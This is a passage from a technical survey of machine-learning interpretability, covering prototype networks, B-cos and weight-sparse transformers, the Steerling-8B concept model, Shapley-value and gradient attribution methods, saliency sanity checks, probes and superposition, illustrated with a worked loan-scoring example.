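Accuracy also suffers if the list of concepts leaves out something important. Many designers therefore add a side channel z, a set of unnamed numbers that goes to the output along with the concepts, so that y = f(ĉ, z). The network can then send most of the useful information through z. Gao and colleagues' survey still counts such hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, but describes them as giving up part of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability. Another approach, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. This makes the concepts more expressive but leaves far more room for leaked information.

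### Prototype networks

Prototype networks compare a new case with stored examples, which avoids the laborious work of naming and labelling concepts. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to patches of training photographs and adds up the similarities.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, z. The model also stores a few prototypes p for each species, in the same format. A common similarity measure is

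s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores about 0.7. The network keeps the best-matching patch for each prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the procedure moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a real training photograph, so there is always a picture to show.

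Changing a prototype changes the similarities and therefore the output, so the design passes the path test. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

The weak point is d. It measures distance between lists of numbers that the network computed, so two patches can be close without looking alike to a person, or for a reason that a person would not guess. The display shows which patches matched but not why. Suppose most training photographs of one species show it against snow. The display may put one head beside another, and a viewer will assume that the shape of the beak decided the match, when the network actually matched the bright background. Testing this would require editing the background and checking whether the similarity remains.

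Language models can use prototypes too. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from a small mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a neighbourhood of similar training examples. They note that it works at a much smaller scale than their own model.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks need neither named concepts nor stored examples. They change the basic calculation inside the network so that the whole computation collapses into a weighted sum of the input. An ordinary unit computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. A B-cos unit drops the bias, scales the weights to length 1 (written ŵ) and computes

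(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 2 and an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights, the output is 0.25 instead of the ordinary 0.5. A unit can therefore give a strong output only if its weights line up closely with the input, and training pushes the weights towards the patterns that matter for the task.

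The formula has a second useful property. For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number, and multiplying it into the weights gives a unit of the form w(x)·x. If every layer has this form, the layers multiply together into one matrix:

output = W(x)·x

Each word or pixel then has a contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. In an ordinary network, the biases would be left over, with no obvious way to divide them among the inputs.

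An exact sum can still divide the credit questionably. For an applicant with both advantages, the interaction in the loan model can be written as (0.3·x2)·x1, which credits it all to income, or as (0.3·x1)·x2, which credits it all to low debt, and both are correct linear summaries. The same ambiguity arises in the attention layers of a language model, which mix information between words using weights computed from those words. The B-cos summary treats these weights as part of W(x), so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no credit.

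B-cos networks began in computer vision. *B-cosification* (2024) converted CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, into a B-cos network and kept its accuracy closer to the original than a rival method did. In *B-cos LM* (2025), Wang, Rao and colleagues converted BERT and two similar models while fine-tuning them to classify text. BERT is a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters in its base version. The converted BERT lost about one percentage point of accuracy on news topics and hate speech, and 4.21 points on film reviews.

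To test the explanations, the researchers masked the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On news topics, the built-in B-cos explanations scored 64.2, against 58.0 for LIME on the same model. The researchers also spliced together texts from different classes and checked how much of the credit for each class went to the text from that class. B-cos explanations did best in every comparison except the splicing test on film reviews, where they scored 70.3 and Shapley value sampling, a model-agnostic method, scored 71.3 on the ordinary BERT.

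### Weight-sparse transformers

The B-cos summary gives each word's contribution but not the procedure the network followed. A team at OpenAI led by a different Gao tried to make that procedure readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In a transformer, the standard design for language models, almost all weights are normally nonzero, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated calculations. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

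The team then looked for the part of a model that handles a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels, called a circuit, that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

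The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then uses the first signal to find where the string began and copies the second signal from there to the end of the string. The copied signal determines the closing mark. When the researchers removed only the circuits' nodes from the network, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

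A second circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested, let researchers predict an error that they could not have predicted from the model's outputs alone. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 40 tokens (words or pieces of code) give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that at least some findings from sparse models apply to ordinary ones.

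*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

These circuits are still small, isolated examples. The team interpreted three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. In more complex tasks, single concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

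Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, in training and in use. Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to read, but the team could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. To work around the heavy computation, the team trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two. When the team flipped the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Here the sparse model explains a different model, so the explanation is post-hoc.

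### From small models to eight billion parameters

Other designs accept a less complete explanation in exchange for a more capable language model. Backpack models, introduced by Hewitt and colleagues in 2023, give every word in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors. "Bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. The prediction for the next word comes from a weighted sum:

scores for the next word = Unembed( Σ αi(x)·vi )

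The vi are the sense vectors of the words so far, the αi are non-negative weights that depend on the context, and Unembed converts the weighted sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Editing a sense vector changes every prediction that uses it. But the weights come from an ordinary transformer that nobody can read, and Gao and colleagues warn in their survey that adding up fixed senses may not capture meanings that combine in more complicated ways. The first Backpack language model had 170 million parameters and matched the training loss of an ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million.

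*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to text in a model called CB-LLM. An earlier method had to query GPT-4 about every text and covered only 250 texts per data set, while CB-LLM handles data sets of more than 500,000 texts and can also generate text. Its training penalises a side channel for containing information about the named concepts. This stops the channel from duplicating those concepts, but it can still carry information about anything else.

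Guide Labs extended the bottleneck approach with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters released in February 2026. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. To get concept labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus.

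Nine annotators also had to name concepts after seeing only the words most typical of each. They found a recognisable idea 55% of the time and judged the words incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated machine-written names higher than those written by people (3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5).

Just before the output, Steerling splits its internal state h into three parts:

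h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover

The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible word splits into the same three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

This split is exact, but only because the leftover is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts from h. Any ordinary language model's scores could be split just as exactly using arbitrary directions. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the leftover dominated, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, they randomly suppressed the leftover during training, and they measured

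concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

The share was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after training on instructions. Both figures count the unnamed concepts as explained, so the share for the named concepts alone must be lower. The team tried removing the leftover entirely in a smaller model, but decided to keep it because that model lost too much capability.

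Steerling also had trouble with the path test. When researchers tried to steer the model after its main training run by adding a concept's direction to its internal states, roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength. They then trained the model to respond to such changes. Afterwards, an AI judge gave steered text 1.247 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.064 for quality. Naming the concept in the earlier version's prompt had scored 0.908 and 1.588, so steering expressed the concept more strongly but produced worse text.

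*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that included Steerling, replaced Steerling's concept values with chosen targets. It concluded more generally that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors. The study describes Steerling's concepts as medical, but only about 8% of Guide Labs' concepts fall under medicine, so a poor result in medicine would be weak evidence about the other subjects.

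### What readability costs a language model

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of about the same size. The average score for base models covers seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and the average for instruction-tuned models covers six.

| Model | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
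| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company calls Steerling competitive because its base average is within about 10% of the other models', which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is fair for the base models in the first column, where Steerling beats two older models, but not for the instruction-tuned models in the second, where it scores about 40% below LLaMA3. The second column is closer to what a user would notice, since people mostly use instruction-tuned models.

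The table cannot show how much of the gap is due to readability, since the models also differ in data, computation and training method. Two problems in Steerling's training were unrelated to concepts. Its main training run included little mathematics and code, and a badly chosen masking schedule damaged its general knowledge, which a shorter second run had to restore.

A cleaner comparison comes from much smaller models that Guide Labs trained on the same data with and without the concept module. Guide Labs concludes from these that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence is encouraging but biased, as the researchers point out. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling. It therefore holds back the smallest readable models most, which makes readable models appear to improve faster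 with size than they would at larger sizes. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

In the same experiments, larger models identified the concepts more accurately and relied less on the leftover, which suggests that readability improves with scale. But a model may become less readable with later training. Instruction tuning raised the measured overlap between Steerling's named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, making the two harder to tell apart.

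Steerling trails the frontier by much more than it trails models of its own size. Before instruction tuning, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Guide Labs argues that its scaling results make a readable frontier model feasible, but nobody has built one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in models not designed to be read.

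## Model-oriented methods I: feature attribution from tree structure and gradients

Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks are too complex for people to interpret directly, so their outputs are usually explained by feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Anyone who can query a model can estimate these numbers by changing the inputs and observing the output. Access to the model's splits or gradients often makes it possible to compute them exactly, or hundreds of times faster.

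The loan applicant with a stable income and low debt scores 0.9, and an applicant with neither advantage scores 0.2. An attribution has to divide the difference of 0.7 between income and debt.

### The Shapley value

Because of the interaction, the split depends on which feature improves first. Starting from the weaker applicant, there are two possible orders.

| Order | Income adds | Low debt adds |
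|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Debt first | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For n features, the formula is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is ½.

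The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* lists four properties that no other attribution formula satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference, here 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value. The interaction term alone treats income and debt alike, so each gets half of its 0.3.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
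- Linearity (or additivity): if a model is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

The properties that seem to make the Shapley value the one right answer apply only after the analyst has chosen v. The loan model cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to decide what to put in its place. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three common choices. The table applies them to the loan applicant, assuming that the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the records. It includes x3, which f does not use but which always equals x1 in the records.

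| Where the missing values come from | Income | Low debt | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one fixed applicant with 0 everywhere | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interventional: random records | 0.2625 | 0.1625 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Conditional: random records that match the known features | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

The total falls to 0.425 in the last two rows because the comparison is now with the average score of 0.475. The conditional version gives x3 as much credit as income, since learning x3 is as informative as learning x1. It also makes low debt look more important than income. These attributions fairly describe what an observer can learn about the score from each feature, but they are misleading about what the model computes. The baseline and interventional versions describe the model's computation better, but they can evaluate the model on combinations that never occur,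 such as x1 = 1 with x3 = 0.

Attributions also depend on which records are used for comparison. In an example from *Shapley Values*, a random forest gives a penguin a 21% chance of being female, compared with an average of 51%. When the penguin is compared only with others of its own species, body weight becomes the main reason for the low figure.

### TreeSHAP

The formula needs v for every subset of the features, and 100 features have about 10^30 subsets. Model-agnostic methods such as KernelSHAP therefore approximate the sum. For trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how to compute the sum without going through every subset.

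The TreeSHAP algorithm starts with a simple way to compute v(S) from a tree. It follows the applicant's branch when a test uses a feature in S; otherwise it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. The sum of the weighted leaf values is v(S). In the four-leaf loan tree, knowing only that income is stable leads to the leaves 0.5 and 0.9 with equal weight, so v = 0.7.

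To avoid repeating this walk for every set, TreeSHAP works leaf by leaf. Each feature tested on the way to a leaf gets two numbers. The first, o, is 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The second, z, is the share of training cases that went towards the leaf at that test. A leaf's contribution to v(S) is its value multiplied by o for each feature in S and by z for each of the others. Adding income to S therefore just replaces one z with one o, and the leaf's part in income's Shapley value is

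leaf value × (o − z for income) × (½·z + ½·o for debt)

The last factor averages over the two orders, debt after income and debt before income. For the applicant with both advantages, every z is ½.

| Leaf | Value | o − z for income | Debt factor | Part of income's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income, high debt | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Stable income, high debt | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 | +0.0625 |
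| Unstable income, low debt | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.1125 |
| Stable income, low debt | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.3375 |

The parts add up to 0.2625, the interventional value from before.

With longer paths, the debt factor becomes a sum over all sets of the other features on the path. Here the structure of the tree saves the work twice. Features that are not on the path to a leaf cannot affect that leaf, so they drop out. And the Shapley fraction depends only on the size of a set, so the algorithm needs just one total per size. A path with ten features has 1,024 sets but only 11 sizes. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains the trick behind the newer versions with a polynomial. In the notation used here, multiply out

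(z1 + o1·y)(z2 + o2·y)(z3 + o3·y)...

and the number in front of y² is the total for all sets of size two. Multiplying out D brackets takes about D² steps instead of 2^D. The 2018 algorithm does the same bookkeeping as it descends the tree, updating its totals at every test. It removes a feature from the totals when the tree tests that feature a second time, and again at the leaf to get the total for the other features.

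SHAP values are linear and a boosted model is a sum of trees, so the values for the individual trees can be added to get those for the whole model. For T trees, each with L leaves and depth D, and M features, Tree SHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, this means about 10^8 steps instead of 10^36, and Lundberg and colleagues report a running time of 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced D² to D.

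The result is exact, but there was some confusion about which definition of v(S) it is exact for. The 2018 paper presents v(S) as the true conditional average, which the walk down the tree does not compute. The loan tree never tests x3, so if only x3 = 1 is known, the walk returns 0.475, although applicants with x3 = 1 average 0.7. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) notes that the algorithm is not correct as stated and proves that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can fix it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a longer paper on the method, defines the average by the walk itself, which makes the values exact by definition. Current software also offers an interventional mode that takes the missing values from a held-out set of cases, as *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes. That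 mode has a clearer meaning because its result doesn't depend on how the tree arranges its tests.

The older shortcut for trees, known as the Saabas method, follows the applicant's path and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output. This amounts to considering the features in a single order, and Lundberg and colleagues show that it can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. Suppose a tree tests fever first and gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, cough gets 40 points for a patient with both symptoms. Now suppose the model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and the new tree tests cough first. For the same patient, cough's credit drops to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

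TreeSHAP can also separate interactions from the effects of single features. It does this by computing the values twice, once with a second feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. In the loan example, this gives 0.225 for income, 0.125 for debt and 0.075 for the pair, the same terms as in the centred explainable boosting machine.

### Exact values for other kinds of model

Exact Shapley values are unusually easy to compute for trees. Marzouk and colleagues worked out how the computation time grows for several kinds of model. "Hard" in the table means at least NP-hard or coNP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

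| Model | Baseline or interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, tree ensembles that output a number | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid and recurrent neural networks | Hard | Hard |

The gap between the two kinds of ensemble comes from the final step. A score is a sum of trees, so linearity applies. A vote applies a cut-off to the sum, so the trees no longer contribute separately. A lender can avoid the problem by explaining the score instead of the decision, but the two explanations differ. For the loan decision, income and debt each receive a credit of 0.5 when the baseline is the applicant with neither advantage, because approval needs both.

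Final steps other than a cut-off can also cause problems. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that exact conditional SHAP values are hard to compute even for logistic regression, although they are easy to compute for the weighted sum it passes to the sigmoid if the features are independent.

These results concern the worst case, and researchers continue to find exceptions. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the first exact algorithm for tensor networks, models that store a large function as many small arrays multiplied together. It also identifies layer width as a central obstacle in binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values. This finding might help with narrow networks but is unlikely to help with the wide ones in common use, for which researchers rely on gradients.

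### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network's software already computes gradients for training, so one backward pass gives the output's sensitivity to every pixel or word. To get a gradient for the loan model, suppose that x1 and x2 can take any value between 0 and 1. Then

∂f/∂x1 = 0.3 + 0.3·x2 and ∂f/∂x2 = 0.1 + 0.3·x1

For the applicant with both advantages, the gradients are 0.6 and 0.4. A common variant multiplies each gradient by its input, which changes nothing here because both inputs are 1. The gradients add up to 1.0 rather than the 0.7 difference to explain, because the interaction term adds 0.3 to both and is counted twice. The gradients are correct, but they measure sensitivity, and sensitivities need not add up to the output.

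Gradients can also be zero for features that matter, a problem called saturation. For example, a network that outputs a + b, capped at 1, has a gradient of zero at a = b = 1 because a small change to either input has no effect. Using the plain gradient as the attribution would therefore assign zero to both inputs.

Integrated gradients deals with both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

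IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal α. The gradient for income is 0.3 + 0.3·α, which averages 0.45, and the gradient for debt is 0.1 + 0.3·α, which averages 0.25. For the saturated network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. In practice, the computer averages the gradient at sampled points along the line.

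The values always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.

Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here only because the interaction is a simple product. If the model contained x1²·x2 instead of x1·x2, the four applicants' scores and the Shapley values would not change, but integrated gradients would give 0.5 and 0.2. The method also uses the model's behaviour between the four real cases. Intermediate values make sense for pixel brightness, but with yes/no features they make the explanation depend on applicants who cannot exist.

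The choice of baseline has a larger effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several options: zeros, the average input, random training cases and special references such as a blurred copy of an image. Zeros are a common default but can be arbitrary. If the lender's debt column used 1 for high debt instead of low debt, an all-zero baseline would represent an applicant with low debt and an unstable income, who scores 0.3. Income would then get 0.6 and debt nothing, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a similar experiment on images, in which Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network to cancel it out. The predictions stayed the same, but the integrated gradients changed.

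An approved applicant is often a useful baseline for explaining a loan refusal. Against this baseline, the refused applicant with a stable income and high debt gets attributions of 0 for income and −0.4 for debt, which correctly identify the debt as the reason for the refusal.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

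Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj) · Rj

where ai is the activation of unit i, wij is the weight from i to j, and zj is everything that unit j received, including its bias.

A small network can reproduce the four loan scores with a single hidden unit, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Its output is 0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·h. For the applicant with both advantages, h is 1 and the output is 0.9, which LRP divides as follows:

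1. The constant gets 0.2, income 0.3, debt 0.1 and the hidden unit 0.3.
2. The hidden unit received 1 from income, 1 from debt and −1 from its bias. It therefore passes 0.3 to income, 0.3 to debt and −0.3 to the bias.
3. In total, income has 0.6, debt has 0.4 and the constants have −0.1.

The total is conserved, but the two features get the same values as with gradient times input. The basic rule always gives this result in ReLU networks like this one. Other rules can give different results. One passes relevance only along positive contributions, so income and debt each get half of the hidden unit's 0.3, which brings the totals to 0.45 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.2 for the constant. These values match the Shapley values here, but the rule doesn't guarantee a match in general.

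*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains why transformers needed new rules for propagating relevance. Transformers rescale each token's numbers using an average and a spread computed from those same numbers, and their attention weights also depend on the input. Both steps break the conservation of relevance. One solution is to treat the attention weights as fixed, but then, as in B-cos networks, a word gets no credit if it only affects how much attention other words receive. A newer method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

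The same study compared two methods that use a model's internals, AttnLRP and the plain gradient, with KernelSHAP, which only queries the model. On an image transformer, KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds per image, AttnLRP 0.10 and the gradient 0.02. The researchers then erased the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how much of the class score remained on average, so lower was better. AttnLRP scored 6.43, KernelSHAP 7.50 and the gradient 8.08. In this test, AttnLRP was both faster and more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the gradient was faster but less accurate. KernelSHAP was at a disadvantage, though, because it divided each image into only 80 regions to keep the number of queries manageable.

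### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map A, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to each map, averages it over the grid to get one weight per map, and combines the maps:

αk = average of ∂y/∂Ak over all positions

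heatmap = ReLU( Σk αk·Ak )

Suppose one map detects beaks and has weight 0.5, while another detects snow and has weight −0.2. A position with a beak activation of 2 and a snow activation of 1 has a score of 0.8. A position with only snow has a negative score, which ReLU sets to 0. The software then enlarges the grid of scores and lays it over the photograph.

Because the grid is coarse, the heatmap shows regions instead of single pixels. Heatmaps can also be hard to interpret. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network classified a photograph of a dog next to a book as a greyhound with 35% probability, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Either the explanation is wrong or the network really relied on the book, and the heatmap alone isn't enough to tell which.

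### Randomization tests

People tended to judge such heatmaps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this can be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps from before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. If a heatmap explains what the network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

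The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network had random weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map for random weights as for trained ones, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were in between. Both methods multiply by the input, so a bird's shape remained visible, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately.

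Later work has weakened the case for treating this as a list of methods to avoid, as many readers did. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the test favours methods with noisy output. Pure noise does extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens above them, and a faithful map should show that. In their own tests, which covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that score well under randomization.

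The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, which supports part of the original result.

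Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. Another randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps directly. No method was consistently best across their networks and data sets.

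Researchers still use the test in 2026, mostly as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the similarity measure. After randomization, the model's built-in map looks like a clear failure by one measure, with a similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

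In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of plant disease detection, the correlation for Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 when only the classifier at the top of the network was randomized. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, it was still 0.75. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. This conclusion may be too harsh, since Binder and colleagues' second objection applies directly to a network with intact lower layers. When the whole network was randomized, the correlations were much closer, at 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad. A map that survives complete randomization is good evidence against a method, but passing this test does not show that the method's maps are correct.

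### The price of using internals

Each of these methods depends on a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP needs splits and leaves. Gradients are useless for a decision tree because its output changes only in jumps at the thresholds, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out like the image, and LRP needed new rules for transformers. Whenever a new architecture becomes popular, researchers have to work out the mathematics again, and until they do, its users may have no reliable method of this kind.

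Attribution scores are also hard to compare. For one applicant and one model, a stable income has received scores of 0.125, 0.2625, 0.45 and 0.6, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: how to define a missing feature, what to compare the input with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass backwards. They want every study to report these choices along with its heatmap or ranking. General results on disagreement between methods are consistent with this.

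Suppose the lender replaces its boosted trees with a neural network and switches from TreeSHAP to integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. The reported contribution of a stable income rises from 0.26 to 0.45. An auditor might conclude that the new model relies more heavily on income, even though both models could be computing exactly the same scores.

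## Model-oriented methods II: finding what a network computes inside

The lender cannot tell from an attribution of 0.45 for income whether a network adds up the two advantages separately or first checks whether the applicant has both. To find out, someone has to look at the steps between the input and the output.

### Turning hidden units into rules

The decompositional methods of the 1990s treat each unit of a network as a switch and write a rule for when it is on. For the small loan network, with h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the score 0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·h, this takes three steps:

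1. Hidden unit: x1 + x2 − 1 is above 0 only if both features are 1. The rule is "h is on if stable income and low debt".
2. Output unit: approval needs a score of 0.6, so the weights of the active inputs must add up to at least 0.4. The weights are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.3 for h. No single input is enough, but any two are. The rule is "approve if at least two of the three are on".
3. Substitution: with h replaced by its own rule, every pair comes down to the same condition, "approve if stable income and low debt".

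This rule is correct, and the procedure could never have produced the x3 rule, because x3 has no weight in the network.

Checking every combination of inputs, as step 2 did for three inputs, quickly becomes impractical. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, and a neuron in a language model takes thousands of numbers as input. Shortcuts such as "at least two of three" rules made the search faster, but substituting rules layer by layer can still multiply the number of rules. Neurons in modern networks also respond in degrees, so an on/off rule loses information. A rule only helps if people know what its parts mean. In the example, the parts were income and debt, but in a deep network they are mostly other units that nobody has named.

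Researchers therefore use current methods to make narrower claims about what a network represents and which parts affect the output, rather than to produce a complete set of rules.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains the probe on them to estimate the probability that an input has a given property. The network does not change. If the probe works on new inputs, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might work out the property by itself.

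A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose a network that scores scanned bank statements also encodes which bank issued them, because the logo is on every page, but its later layers give this no weight. A probe would predict the bank's name almost perfectly, although the name never affects a score. Correlations can also make a probe's result misleading. Since x3 equals x1 in all the lender's records, a probe could appear to find x3 in a network that never received it.

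Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. This makes it hard to get a list of things to look for by going through the neurons one by one. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

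The usual explanation has been superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts point in different directions, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then takes part in all three concepts, so its value alone is hard to interpret. The concepts interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together.

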